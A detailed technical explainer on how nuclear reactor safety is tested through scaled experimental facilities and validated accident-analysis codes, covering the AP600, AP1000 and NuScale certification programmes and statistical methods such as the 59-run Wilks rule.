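Pipe friction depends partly on the Reynolds number, uD/ν, where u is the fluid's velocity, D is the pipe's diameter, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. If an APEX pipe has 1/48 of the cross-sectional area of the plant's pipe, its diameter is about a seventh as large. At half the velocity, its Reynolds number is about 1/14 of the plant's. Matching the plant's Reynolds number would require increasing the velocity in APEX about 14-fold, but then the ratio of buoyancy to inertia would no longer match the plant's. The Reynolds number mismatch does little harm in APEX because bends and valves cause most of the resistance in the safety-injection lines.

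Designers of a scaled test choose which mismatches with the real plant to accept. For the AP1000 tests, the university left APEX's steam generators unchanged, although the real plant's steam generators had many more tubes than in the earlier design. As a result, the model could not match the circulation through the main loop early in a small leak. The NRC report justified this on the grounds that the flows through the passive safety systems would still scale properly.

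Heat stored in metal is one of three common distortions in small models. In a full-height pipe with 1/712 of the plant's flow area, each litre of water touches about 27 times as much wall as in the plant. As the water cools, the wall releases heat into it, like an extra source of decay heat. The model also loses proportionally more heat to the room. APEX's builders packed ceramic around the heated core to reduce this distortion.

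Surface tension also limits how far a test can be scaled down. In a narrow tube, a steam bubble can fill the whole width and push a slug of water ahead of it, but in a wide pipe the steam slips past the water. To avoid this, Bestion and colleagues recommend a diameter more than about 32 to 40 times a characteristic length that depends on surface tension and gravity. For boiling water at atmospheric pressure, this length is about 2.5 millimetres, so the pipe should be at least 8 to 10 centimetres wide.

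The third is reduced pressure. Westinghouse's *Test Specification for Long-Term Cooling Test* (1994) limited APEX to 400 pounds per square inch (2.8 megapascals), while the plant operates at about 15.5 megapascals. Steam at the lower pressure is about a seventh as dense. In the NRC report's analysis of how the reactor loses pressure, this change in fluid properties caused the largest distortion, a factor of two. Westinghouse therefore relied on SPES-2, a high-pressure facility in Italy, for the early phases of a small leak, and on APEX for the later, low-pressure ones.

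Wulff and Rohatgi (1998), in *System Scaling for the Westinghouse AP600 Pressurized Water Reactor*, tested how well this division of labour worked. They scaled 127 phenomena for a one-inch break in the AP600 and classed 75 as important. They considered a phenomenon acceptably reproduced if the facility's scaling group was between half and twice the plant's value. By that standard, every important phenomenon except two was reproduced in at least one of APEX, SPES and the Japanese facility ROSA. One exception was the flow of water from the pressurizer late in the accident, which Bessette and Di Marzo thought APEX's designers had undervalued. In ROSA and SPES, the error was on the safe side. For APEX, the scaling analysis could not determine the direction of the error, because the distortion had two competing effects.

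A factor of two in either direction is a loose tolerance, and specialists do not always agree on how well a given model represents a plant. Wulff and Rohatgi found "serious limitations" in the earlier analyses by Westinghouse and the Idaho laboratory, and their conclusions about some distortions conflicted with those analyses.

### Counterpart tests

Engineers can look for distortions by running the same accident in facilities of different sizes. In a counterpart test, they match the starting pressures and temperatures, the scaled power, the size and position of the break, the behaviour of the safety systems and the timing of operators' actions. If the results still differ, the facilities themselves are probably the cause.

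Bestion and colleagues describe a series of small-break tests in five facilities, with volumes from 1/712 to 1/48 of a plant's. The overall results were similar, which is good evidence that size had little effect over that range. But all five facilities kept the plant's full height, which made them disproportionately tall and thin, and comparing them with each other would not reveal a distortion they all shared. Even the largest had only 1/48 of a plant's volume. For some local processes, engineers can get the missing full-size data from separate-effects tests, such as those in Germany's UPTF facility.

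Comparing facilities of different heights is more revealing but harder to arrange. In *Appliance of scaling methodologies for designing counterpart experiments*, Lorduy-Alós, Gallardo and Verdú designed a counterpart, for a larger Japanese facility, to a test of a total power failure in South Korea's ATLAS loop. Their computer simulations gave an equivalent sequence of events, but with distorted timing.

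Less exact comparisons can also be useful. In one APEX test with several simulated failures, the water level fell low enough to uncover part of the core. Similar tests in ROSA, which has the plant's full height, did not uncover it. The NRC report attributes the difference to APEX's emergency water tank. The tank can drain into the reactor only after the reactor's pressure falls below that of the water column. Because the column is a quarter as tall in the model, the pressure had to fall further and the water arrived late, an error on the safe side. This explanation is plausible, but the ROSA tests represented the less powerful AP600, which may also have contributed to the difference.

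### Salt, sodium and helium

The scaling method is the same for other coolants, but the important dimensionless groups change and fewer earlier tests are available. The real coolant may also be too hot, corrosive or expensive for a university laboratory, so engineers often use a substitute fluid with similar dimensionless properties.

Using a substitute fluid gives the designer less freedom over the size of the model. Marcel, Rohde and Van der Hagen (2008), in *Fluid-to-fluid modeling of natural circulation boiling loops for stability analysis*, modeled a boiling reactor with the refrigerant Freon instead of water. They had to scale every dimension, vertical and horizontal, by the same factor, which also fixed the timing.

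A simpler calculation for a liquid that does not boil shows why. Matching the Reynolds number requires u_R × H_R = ν_R. Matching the Richardson number, with temperatures chosen so that βΔT is the same, requires u_R = √H_R. Together they give H_R = ν_R^(2/3), so the choice of fluid sets the model's height. The heat-transfer oil Dowtherm A at around 90°C is a common substitute for molten lithium-beryllium fluoride at 650°C. The oil's ν is about a third of the salt's, so the model should be about half the plant's size, and it needs about 2% of the power. The two liquids also have similar Prandtl numbers, which compare how readily a fluid spreads momentum and heat.

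Hot water is a good substitute for sodium in studies of flow and mixing because its kinematic viscosity is almost the same. But sodium conducts heat about a hundred times better, so a water model is a poor guide to temperatures.

Nitrogen can replace helium in some tests because it has nearly the same Prandtl number, and the same density at a seventh of the pressure. In *Scaling analysis for the high temperature Gas Reactor Test Section (GRTS)*, Reyes, Groome and colleagues worked out a reduced-scale model for several important phenomena in a gas-cooled core. Scaling is harder when the helium stops flowing, because much of the heat then leaves by thermal radiation, which depends on the fourth power of absolute temperature. A surface at 500°C radiates about a seventh as much heat as one at 1,000°C. A model run at low temperature would greatly understate the radiation, so the experiment has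 to run close to the real temperatures.

Substitute fluids also do not reproduce the salt's chemistry. Oil at 90°C does not corrode metal as hot salt does, and it will not freeze in a cold pipe, as lithium-beryllium fluoride does below about 460°C. If the reactor's fuel is dissolved in the salt, the salt produces heat throughout its volume, which heater rods cannot reproduce. An applicant has to study these effects in real salt, and some can be studied only in salt that contains uranium and has been inside a reactor.

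## Testing the computer codes that predict accidents

No one can run the full accident on a full-size plant, so the figures in a licence application, such as the highest fuel temperature after a pipe breaks, come from a safety-analysis code. Engineers have checked this code against scaled experiments.

A code divides the plant into many small volumes and calculates the balances of mass, momentum and energy in each one at every short time step. According to the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), which agency staff follow when reviewing codes, these balance equations are exact apart from the assumptions behind them, but there are more unknowns than equations. For instance, the equations do not determine how much heat passes from a hot metal wall into the water beside it. The code fills such gaps with closure relationships, which are formulas, often fitted to experimental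 data, that may hold over a much narrower range than the balance equations. The usual formula for heat carried away by a moving fluid leaves out thermal radiation, so a code that relied on it alone would give wrong results for a gas-cooled reactor whose helium had stopped flowing.

### Semiscale, the hearings and LOFT

Around 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing much larger light-water reactors than before, and calculations were the main evidence that their emergency cooling would work. Engineers in Idaho built Semiscale, a small simulator with an electrically heated nine-inch core, to provide data for checking the codes. Between November 1970 and March 1971, they let its water escape through a simulated pipe break and then injected emergency water. As Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts, steam pressure unexpectedly kept the emergency water from reaching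 the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break.

The Semiscale tests showed that analysts had misjudged a process that could decide the outcome of an accident. They did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, because Semiscale differed too much from a power reactor for its results to apply directly. Engineers lowered the assumed safety margins, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*.

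The Commission issued interim criteria for emergency cooling in June 1971 and opened public hearings on them in January 1972. The hearings lasted more than a year, and critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists used them to question the Commission's experts. Some insiders shared the doubts. Minutes of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, now in the NRC's files, record a Dr Rosen's remark that things appeared worse the more people learned about emergency cooling systems. He also asked whether there would be turmoil if later tests forced changes in reactor designs.

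The final rules came in January 1974, after hearings that a later NRC guide describes as long. They limited the temperature of the fuel cladding to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Appendix K to the rules required pessimistic assumptions in the calculations, including 20% more decay heat than the standard curve of the time.

Rosen had in mind the tests planned for the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), also in Idaho, which was meant to check the codes against a real nuclear core. LOFT produced 50 megawatts of heat. Its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel was in December 1978, almost five years after the rules. The reactor was at half power, and the cladding temperature peaked at just over 500°C. A second test at higher power, in May 1979, reached about 640°C. Both temperatures were far below the limit and lower than the codes had predicted.

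LOFT's core was about half as tall as a commercial one, so these temperatures do not apply directly to a large plant. But they were good evidence that the 1974 assumptions contained a large margin, and they gave code developers measurements from a core with real decay heat.

### Conservative and best-estimate analysis

In a conservative analysis, such as one done under Appendix K, the analyst uses pessimistic assumptions throughout. If the result still stays below the limit, the analyst does not need to calculate its uncertainty. This method is simple and hard to dispute, but its result does not describe a likely accident. An assumption meant to be pessimistic can also turn out to be optimistic. For example, a faster leak empties the reactor sooner, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, which lets gravity-fed emergency water in earlier. The NRC's reviewers therefore do not accept conservatism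 in one part of a calculation as proof that the whole is conservative.

In 1988 the NRC added an alternative, usually known as best estimate plus uncertainty. The analyst uses realistic models, estimates how wrong the result might be, and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Westinghouse and others have used such methods for large breaks since the mid-1990s, partly to gain margin. Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011), in *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model*, give power increases and more flexible operation as reasons for wanting that margin. A more accurate calculation may therefore lead to a plant that runs closer to its limits.

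### The 59-run rule

A realistic calculation has dozens of uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat, the size of the break and the coefficients in the closure relationships. Analysts usually aim to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the possible results fall below the limit, which they can do with surprisingly few runs of the code.

Let T be the temperature that 95% of the possible results stay below. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, draws a random value from each distribution, and runs the code. The result has a 95% chance of falling below T. If the analyst repeats this n times with independent draws, the chance that every result falls below T is 0.95ⁿ. In all other cases, the highest result is at or above T and can serve as an upper bound on it. For 95% confidence, the chance of failure must be no more than 5%:

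0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

The Wilks method, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, runs a code repeatedly with randomly varied inputs. If the highest of 59 results is below the safety limit, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are too. The minimum is 59 because the chance that every run misses the top 5% of possible results is 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.8% with 59. The method suits large codes because the number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain.

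The highest of 59 results can vary considerably from one set of runs to the next. An analyst who uses the second-highest result gets a steadier answer but needs 93 runs for the same confidence. The analyst must also fix the number of runs in advance. A company that made two sets of 59 runs and reported only the set with the lower maximum would raise the chance of failure from 4.8% to about 9.5%.

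The rule covers only the uncertainty the analyst assigned to the inputs. If the input distributions are too narrow, the bound will be too low. An error in the form of the equations affects all 59 runs in the same way. If a code could not represent steam holding back emergency water, for example, every run would show the water reaching the core. The same is true of a closure relationship used outside the range of the experiments it was based on. The spread of the results shows how sensitive the code is to its inputs, but not whether the code is right.

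The measurements used to check a code also have errors. In *About the Calculation Error Evaluation*, Bogdan, Kovalevich and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainty in a code's inputs with the measurement uncertainty in the validation experiments. This gives a fuller estimate of error, but only for tested conditions.

Machine learning can reduce the computing needed for repeated calculations. For example, Idaho National Laboratory's *Demonstration Plant Fuel Reload Process* (2024) describes an approach that uses AI to search for good ways of reloading a reactor's fuel with less computing. In a safety analysis, a machine-learning model trained on a code's results and used in its place would repeat the code's errors and add some of its own, so it would not replace any experiments.

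### Regulatory Guide 1.203

Finding errors in a code's equations requires comparing its predictions with experiments. The NRC set out a process for this, with 20 steps in four groups, in Regulatory Guide 1.203, issued in December 2005. The guide applies to an evaluation model, which is the code or codes together with the inputs, assumptions and procedures for using them. TerraPower is following the guide for the Natrium reactor and has published its method, together with the NRC staff's evaluation, in *Design Basis Accident Methodology for In-Vessel Events without Radiological Release* (TerraPower, 2025).

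Steps 1 to 4 define what the model must do. The developer chooses the accidents and the plant, then the figures of merit, then the components and processes to include, and then ranks the phenomena in a PIRT. TerraPower chose three accidents: a loss of outside power, an unwanted withdrawal of control rods and a loss of the normal heat sink. Its figures of merit are the temperature at the centre of the fuel (limited to 1,080°C), the temperature of the sodium, and the time the cladding spends at high temperature. It also excluded accidents in which sodium boils, so the model needs to represent only liquid sodium but may not be used for those accidents.

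In steps 5 to 9, the developer assembles the measurements by setting objectives for the data, doing a scaling analysis, gathering existing data and running new tests, and then evaluating the distortions and measurement errors. TerraPower plans one electrically heated integral facility and four separate-effects tests to cover eight important phenomena. Evidence on how a core's power responds to temperature will come from older sodium-cooled reactors.

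In steps 10 to 12, the developer plans the model, decides how its parts fit together and adds the closure relationships. The developer first uses separate-effects data here, because many of these formulas come from such data.

Steps 13 to 20 test the finished model. The developer first checks the origin and range of the individual closure relationships (step 13), compares their predictions with separate-effects data (14) and assesses whether they still hold at full size (15). The developer then examines the balance equations and numerical methods (16) and the model's ability to represent the plant's components (17), compares the whole model with integral tests (18) and looks for errors that change with scale (19). Finally, the developer estimates the remaining bias and uncertainty (20). If the model is not good enough, the developer returns to an earlier step.

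The developer has to do all of this with one frozen version of the model, because even small changes can have unintended effects. Eltawila (2005), in *Publication of Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120*, reports that companies' main concern in both rounds of public comment was having to repeat the entire process after a minor correction to an approved method, and that the NRC responded with a worked example of a reduced review.

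In the NRC's process, experts decide which phenomena rank highly, which data apply and how to measure agreement. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticises the process for leaving this subjective evidence implicit, which makes it hard for an outsider to see how much of the conclusion rests on it.

### Compensating errors

An integral test checks the interactions that separate-effects tests leave out, but a code can match it for the wrong reasons.

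The NRC's review plan gives an example from large-break accidents in which one error in a code hid another. The code predicted the peak cladding temperature well during reflood, when emergency water refills the core, even though it predicted the proportion of steam in the core inaccurately. Suppose that a code puts 20% too little water in the core but has each kilogram of water remove 25% too much heat. The predicted cooling is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 times the true value. In a plant where the code gets the amount of water right, it will overstate the cooling by 25%.

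Such errors often arise when developers adjust a code until it fits a particular integral test. The main defence is to compare the code with every important measurement in a test, including water levels, flows and steam fractions as well as the final temperature. Separate-effects tests help because they check the two factors one at a time, and tests at different scales help because two errors are unlikely to cancel in all of them. Records from operating plants are full-scale but less useful, because plant instruments seldom provide enough detail to check individual formulas. The NRC therefore usually treats them only as supporting evidence.

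### Different users, different answers

The result also depends on the person who runs the code. The user decides how to divide the plant into volumes, which optional formulas to switch on and how to represent a valve or a break. The Nuclear Energy Agency has organised comparisons of codes with experiments since the 1970s. Some were blind, meaning that the organisers described the test facility and the starting conditions but withheld the measurements until every team had submitted its prediction. Teams using the same code have obtained clearly different results, which sometimes varied about as much as results from different codes. Calculations tend to match the measurements better once teams have seen them, which is a reason to give less weight to a match that an applicant obtained afterwards.

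The 59-run rule does not account for this effect, since one team normally uses one plant model for all 59 runs. The NRC's reviewers therefore look for detailed user instructions and check that the plant calculation uses the same code options as the validation runs. They also check that either the code stops if a required input is missing or out of range, or an independent reviewer checks the inputs. Software design also matters, and in a research plan from the 1990s the NRC complained that its older codes needed frequent intervention by the user.

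### Models for reactors without water

A code validated for one light-water reactor may not be ready even for another. *NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing* (Rhee, Kukita and Schultz, 1995) reported that existing codes had not been checked enough at the AP600's low pressures and weak driving forces. For other coolants, developers have to replace many of the closure relationships and much of the data.

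X-energy's model for the Xe-100 shows how long this can take. In the NRC's *Safety Evaluation of Xe-100 Topical Report* (2023), the staff found no serious errors but could not judge whether the model was adequate, because the company had not yet developed steps 13 to 20. Some areas had too little design detail or validation data to use the method. The staff also observed that developers had in the past completed the process as "a backwards-looking step", to confirm decisions they had already made. X-energy submitted another report on its accident analysis in April 2024. The NRC has since audited the company's work to qualify two of the codes, as described in the NRC's *GOTHIC and Flownex Analysis Codes Qualification Topical Report*.

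TerraPower was further along in April 2025, when the NRC staff accepted its method for Natrium, but it had fully addressed only 8 of the 20 steps. The scaling analysis was still in progress, and the company had not yet run its new tests. The staff judged the plans acceptable, made no finding on the unfinished work, and required TerraPower to justify it in later applications.

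## The test programmes for the AP600, AP1000 and NuScale reactors

The AP600 was the first reactor with passive emergency cooling that the NRC certified. Westinghouse applied for certification in June 1992, and the NRC (1999) published the certification rule in December 1999. The main disagreement came at the start, when Westinghouse thought it could validate its codes with component tests and one small low-pressure loop, but the NRC's staff also wanted a loop with the plant's full height and pressure.

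### The 1992 dispute over the AP600

The dispute was mostly about small leaks. A large break drops the reactor's pressure almost at once, and emergency water can then flow in easily. In a small leak the pressure stays high, and the AP600 has to lower it in steps. Two core makeup tanks above the reactor are full of cold water containing boron. When the pressurizer's level or pressure falls too far, valves open and the tanks start to feed the reactor. The falling water level in the tanks then triggers four stages of depressurisation valves in turn. Below about 4.8 megapascals, two accumulators use compressed nitrogen to push in more water. The fourth stage brings the reactor close to the pressure of the containment building, and water then runs in by gravity from a large refuelling tank.

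The NRC's researchers had simulated several such accidents, and Taylor described to the commissioners three problems that might occur, any of which could leave the core uncovered. Hot water might circulate between the reactor's pipes and the core makeup tanks, so that the tanks stopped injecting. The level in those tanks controls the depressurisation valves, so the pressure would also stay high. Nitrogen from the empty accumulators might enter the reactor, expand and slow the fall in pressure, and existing models predicted the gas's behaviour very poorly. The fourth-stage valves might also fail to keep the pressure low enough, and the gravity-fed water would then arrive late and in bursts.

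Taylor warned that these simulations needed "extreme caution" because nobody had fully validated their models. He used them to show how uncertain the outcome was, and gave other examples. A break in the pipe between the pressurizer and a core makeup tank could make the pressurizer's level appear too high, which would delay the tanks' operation and therefore the opening of the valves. Operators might also start an ordinary pumped system to avoid opening the fourth stage, and nobody had tested how the pumped and passive systems would affect each other.

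The staff wanted full height because the difference in elevation between components drives the flow, and full pressure because the interactions that concerned them happened before the pressure fell. Taylor gave Westinghouse the option of changing the design instead, for instance by adding a reliable high-pressure injection system. He wrote that the AP600 would be difficult to certify without such a change or an acceptable test programme.

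Westinghouse had already measured heat transfer in three full-length tubes like those of the passive heat exchanger, and planned much more testing. It would test a reduced-size core makeup tank at up to the reactor's full pressure, and blow steam and water through full-size depressurisation valves. The loop at Oregon State University, later named APEX, would test the systems together at up to 300 pounds per square inch (2.1 megapascals).

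Westinghouse's *AP600 Response to NRC Staff Concerns Related to High Pressure, Full Height* (1992) answered eleven concerns from the staff. It argued that the core makeup tanks regulate themselves. While the reactor's pipes are full of water, each tank injects only about 4.5 kilograms a second, but the core doesn't need more. Once steam fills the pipes, the flow rises to about 50 kilograms a second. Circulation of hot water could therefore slow a tank's injection only when the core already had plenty of water. Heating the whole tank would take more than 30 minutes, and by then the decay heat would have fallen enough to offset the weaker injection.

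Westinghouse also argued that a low-pressure loop would exaggerate any interactions, because the volume of steam changes more with pressure at low pressure. An earlier programme, FLECHT-SEASET, provided a precedent. Its low-pressure facility had reproduced all three modes of natural circulation that engineers thought important at high pressure.

The argument about self-regulation was physically sound, and later tests largely confirmed it. The plan was weaker on the end of the high-pressure phase. The Oregon tests needed starting conditions, such as the amount of water left in each tank, and Westinghouse proposed to get the range of these from computer calculations of the AP600. The staff objected that nobody had validated the codes for that part of the accident.

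The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, wrote in *Requirements for Full-Height, Full-Pressure Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Passive* (1992) that the NRC staff had made a good case, but that neither the staff nor Westinghouse had done enough work to defend its position convincingly. On technical grounds, the committee would have waited for Westinghouse's results before deciding. But a full-height programme would take at least three to four years, so the committee recommended starting one immediately if the NRC meant to keep to its schedule.

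The commissioners heard from the staff and Westinghouse on 11 March 1992 but did not rule on the dispute in the instructions that followed. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1992) contained only a request that the staff tell the public promptly if they no longer planned to seek bids for a low-pressure facility of their own. Westinghouse then largely ended the argument by volunteering to run full-height, full-pressure tests at SPES, an existing facility in Italy. In *Full-Height, Full-Pressure Integral System Testing for the Westinghouse AP600 Passive Plant Design*, Ward (1992) told the NRC's chairman in early April that SPES and the Oregon loop together covered the pressure range needed.

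The NRC also had to decide whether to pay for tests of its own. Its staff wanted high-pressure data from ROSA, a much larger facility in Japan, to validate the codes they used to check Westinghouse's work. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected in July. Its *Integral System and Separate Effects Testing in Support of the Westinghouse AP600* (1992) called the case for ROSA unconvincing and warned that the facility's differences from the AP600 would produce behaviour that was hard to explain. A second panel, the NRC's research review committee, supported the staff. Westinghouse would have priority in using SPES, and tests at a different size would help to expose scaling distortions. ROSA also fitted a budget of about $10 million, while a new American facility would have cost $40–50 million and taken about three years to build. The NRC went ahead with the ROSA tests.

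### What the three facilities found

| Facility | Height | Volume (AP600 = 1) | Highest pressure | AP600 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPES-2, Italy | Full | 1/395 | Full | 11 accidents in Westinghouse's plan |
| APEX, Oregon | 1/4 | 1/192 | 2.8 megapascals | 25 in Westinghouse's plan, then more for the NRC |
| ROSA, Japan | Full | 1/30 | Full | 14 in the NRC's first phase |

All three facilities had electrically heated cores. *AP600 Design Certification Program SPES-2 Tests Final Data Report* (Conway, Hundal and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical run. The operators brought the loop up to normal pressure, temperature and flow, held it there for about 500 seconds and opened a valve to start the leak. At this scale, a hole 2.56 millimetres wide represented a two-inch break in the plant. When the pressure fell to 12.4 megapascals, the controls cut the heater power to follow the AP600's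 decay heat. At 11.7 megapascals they opened the core makeup tanks, and about 14 seconds later they shut down the main pumps. The first depressurisation valve opened when a makeup tank was down to 67% of its volume, and the fourth stage followed after the level reached 20%. In many of the tests, the engineers halved the opening of one fourth-stage line to simulate the failure of one of the plant's two valves on that line.

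Some of the test equipment had to be built differently from the plant's to reproduce its behaviour. A small tank strong enough for full pressure has far too much metal for the water it holds, so steam would condense on its cold walls much faster than in the plant. The SPES-2 engineers put a thin-walled tank inside a thick one and pressurised the gap between them to about 7 megapascals, which allowed the inner wall to be thin enough to have the right heat capacity.

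The circulation that Taylor had described did occur, but it did not stop the tanks from draining. In one two-inch leak, water first circulated through each SPES-2 tank at about 0.05 kilograms a second. When the reactor's cold pipes had partly drained, steam reached the tops of the tanks and the flow more than doubled, though at a different time in each tank. In ROSA, the circulation also had an unexpected benefit. Engineers had worried that steam would condense violently when it met the cold water in the tanks. Rhee, Kukita and Schultz (1995), in *NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing in the ROSA/AP600 Test*, reported that this did not happen at the top of the tanks because circulation had already warmed the water there.

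The NRC ran APEX tests to investigate nitrogen from the accumulators. In some, the operators kept this gas out of the system, and in others they added radioactive argon to trace where it went. Nitrogen did not prevent core cooling in any of the design-basis accidents, which a plant must withstand to get a licence. The core stayed covered in all the accidents simulated in SPES-2 and all the design-basis tests that Westinghouse ran in APEX, and it stayed cool in all 14 ROSA tests.

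Late, irregular injection of gravity-fed water was harder to dismiss. In ROSA, oscillations spread through the whole system shortly after the fourth-stage valves opened and continued until cold water from the refuelling tank had greatly reduced boiling in the core. APEX also oscillated during long-term cooling, and the NRC devoted a series of tests to the problem. The oscillations did not uncover the core in the design-basis tests, but a code that did not model them would have omitted a real feature of the accident.

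The tests also produced findings that were not on Taylor's list. During long-term cooling in APEX, steam condensed in the core makeup tanks and refilled them. In ROSA, condensing steam caused pressure oscillations and water hammer, and the pipe that received water from the passive heat exchanger developed a steep temperature gradient, which can strain the metal. Rhee and colleagues marked these effects for closer study. They also found that the passive heat exchanger had a dominant effect on the whole system, keeping the water below boiling until almost the end of depressurisation.

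The component tests affected the hardware more directly. The level gauges on the core makeup tanks trigger the depressurisation valves. Westinghouse had planned to use heated temperature sensors as the gauges, but chose ordinary differential-pressure gauges after they measured the level accurately in the tests, according to Westinghouse (2001). In a preliminary run, high-pressure steam injected into an empty tank deformed the diffuser that spreads incoming steam. Westinghouse concluded that the part would not face such severe conditions in the plant.

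The design also kept changing while the facilities were under construction. In early 1992, each core makeup tank had a pipe to the pressurizer, and a failure of this pipe could have produced the false level reading. The SPES-2 engineers sealed off these pipes for the tests, and the certified design does not have them. A late change to the refuelling tank left ROSA's copy about 34% too small, and the operators needed an extra test to measure the effect.

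### Reusing the AP600 data for the AP1000

The AP600 was never built. Westinghouse turned to the larger AP1000, which has the same arrangement of passive systems, and argued that the AP600 tests also covered the new plant. Its engineers compared the phenomena tables for the two designs. They also divided a small leak into phases and compared the dimensionless groups for each phase in the plant and in the test loops. They found that the SPES-2 and APEX loops were each still suitable for the role they had in the AP600 programme. The separate tests of tanks, valves and heat exchangers covered the range of conditions expected in the AP1000. Westinghouse concluded that codes validated on the AP600 data would also work for the larger reactor.

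The argument was weakest for the transition between the last stage of depressurisation and the start of gravity injection. Westinghouse counted this phase as acceptably scaled in both facilities, but acknowledged in the same report that SPES-2's oversized fourth-stage valves distorted that facility's behaviour during the transition. The evidence for this phase therefore came mainly from APEX. During the same phase, entrainment, which the experts had found to be the main difference between the two plants, could remove water needed to cover the fuel.

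Engineers rebuilt APEX in 2002 to represent the AP1000. They raised its maximum heater power from 600 to 1,000 kilowatts, enlarged the core makeup tanks by 25% and increased the flow area of the fourth-stage valves by 76%. Westinghouse submitted results from design-basis tests in the rebuilt loop, so the certification did not depend on AP600 data alone. The NRC then paid for eight harsher tests between June 2003 and July 2004. Each combined an accident, such as a leak or a total loss of power, with two or more failures of the passive systems.

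The NRC found that steam carried large amounts of water out through the fourth-stage valves, so any code for the AP1000 had to predict or overestimate this effect. The reactor has four fourth-stage valves, two on each side, and the pressurizer is connected to only one side. Gravity injection started later when valves failed on the side without the pressurizer than when they failed on the other side. When both valves on the side without the pressurizer were shut, the water level fell below the top of the core in simulated breaks of a cooling pipe and of an injection line. The heaters representing the fuel began to overheat in two of the eight tests, but not in any design-basis test.

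APEX could reproduce the AP1000's entrainment only while the water level was fairly high. According to the scaling analysis, once the water had dropped about 19 centimetres below the reactor's outlet pipes, steam in APEX would carry off four to six times as much water as it should. The error is on the safe side for judging whether the core stays covered, but it makes APEX less useful for validating a code, because a code might match APEX in this region for reasons that don't apply to the plant.

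The last test took place only two months before NRC staff completed the *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004), in which they concluded that the application met the requirements. The commission certified the design in January 2006. Some questions about full-size behaviour were still to be answered by tests on the first AP1000s built.

### NuScale's test programme

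NuScale's first design was smaller and simpler than either Westinghouse plant. Each module was designed to produce 160 megawatts of heat and about 50 megawatts of electricity, and had no main coolant pumps. The reactor vessel sat inside a narrow steel containment vessel submerged in a pool. In a loss-of-coolant accident, valves would let steam into the containment vessel, where it would condense on the cold wall. The water would collect at the bottom and flow back into the reactor through a second set of valves.

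NuScale tested this sequence in its one-third-height loop at Oregon State University. The loop ran close to the plant's pressure, which avoided much of the argument of 1992. A metal plate between two tall tanks represented the wall between the containment vessel and the pool. Engineers simulated breaks in small pipes and valves that opened by mistake, then compared the pressures and water levels with the predictions of NuScale's code.

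NuScale needed separate tests to establish how much heat the fuel could safely give off. Above a certain rate, the critical heat flux, a layer of steam covers the fuel rod and cooling suddenly gets much worse. This limit depends on the flow of water, and the usual formulas came from reactors with pumps and much faster flow. Westinghouse had a milder version of this problem with the AP600. It tested small bundles of heated rods at Columbia University and extended its formula to flows 60–70% below the previous minimum. NuScale had electrically heated bundles tested at Stern Laboratories in Canada and at a facility in Karlstein, Germany, and fitted new formulas to the results.

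In NuScale's steam generators, feedwater boils inside about 1,380 long, coiled tubes while hot reactor water flows down around them. In most pressurised-water plants, the reactor water flows inside the tubes and the water outside them boils. At the SIET laboratory in Piacenza, Italy, which also housed SPES-2, engineers tested electrically heated coils and then a larger bundle heated by hot water. They measured heat transfer, pressure losses and flow stability.

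### Density wave oscillations

Boiling inside many parallel tubes can make the flow in each one surge back and forth. If slightly less water enters one tube for a moment, the same heat turns a larger share of that water into steam, and a region of lower density travels up the tube. In NuScale's steam generator, the steam leaving a tube has roughly a sixtieth of the density of the feedwater and moves about sixty times as fast. Much of the resistance to flow is therefore near the outlet, and it changes only when the low-density region arrives there.

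All the tubes share the same inlet and outlet chambers, so the total pressure drop along each tube has to stay nearly constant:

Δp(inlet and liquid) + Δp(steam) ≈ constant.

When the resistance in the steam region changes, the inlet flow adjusts after a delay. Depending on its timing, the adjustment can enlarge the original disturbance and cause a density wave oscillation, whose period is typically one to two times the fluid's transit time through the tube. Different tubes can surge at different times, so the total feedwater flow may look steady to the operators while flow in some tubes is reversing.

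The standard remedy is a narrow restriction at each tube's inlet. The pressure loss there changes immediately with the flow, which damps the oscillation. A tighter restriction gives more damping but requires a higher feedwater pressure. NuScale fitted a flow restrictor to every tube.

NuScale's application at first stated that the restrictors would preclude density wave oscillations. During the review, the company changed this to say that the restrictors would reduce the potential for oscillations. The change greatly increased what NuScale had to demonstrate, because an applicant does not have to calculate the damage from oscillations only when they cannot happen. Otherwise, it has to show that the tubes and restrictors can survive them.

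The existing tests did not show this. Engineers had tested the restrictors only with water flowing forwards, but in a strong oscillation the flow reverses, and hot water or steam can pass back through them. The boundary between water and steam also moves up and down the tube, and the repeated heating and cooling can eventually crack the metal. NuScale's main test loop couldn't settle the matter because its coils were much shorter than the plant's, and both the delay and the pressure losses depend on tube length.

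Damaged tubes would be expensive to repair and would also be a safety problem. The tubes form part of the barrier that contains the reactor water, and one of NuScale's passive cooling systems uses them to remove decay heat after a shutdown.

The NRC certified the design in January 2023 but left unresolved whether the tubes would stay sound and leak-tight during oscillations, including reverse flow, and how to calculate the forces on them. Any company applying to build the plant would have to answer these questions in its application. This was a reasonable way to avoid delaying the rest of the design, since oscillation damage builds up gradually and inspectors can look for it. But certification is supposed to settle the safety questions about a standard design once, before anyone orders a plant, and this one left a basic question about a major component to the first customer.

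No customer addressed the question for that version, because NuScale had moved on to a larger one, with each module producing 250 megawatts of heat and 77 megawatts of electricity. For this design the company no longer relied on preventing every oscillation. It developed a method for calculating the conditions in which oscillations begin and assessed the loads they would put on the tubes and restrictors. It then relied on operating limits, monitoring and tube inspections to keep any damage small. The NRC's staff approved the larger design in May 2025.

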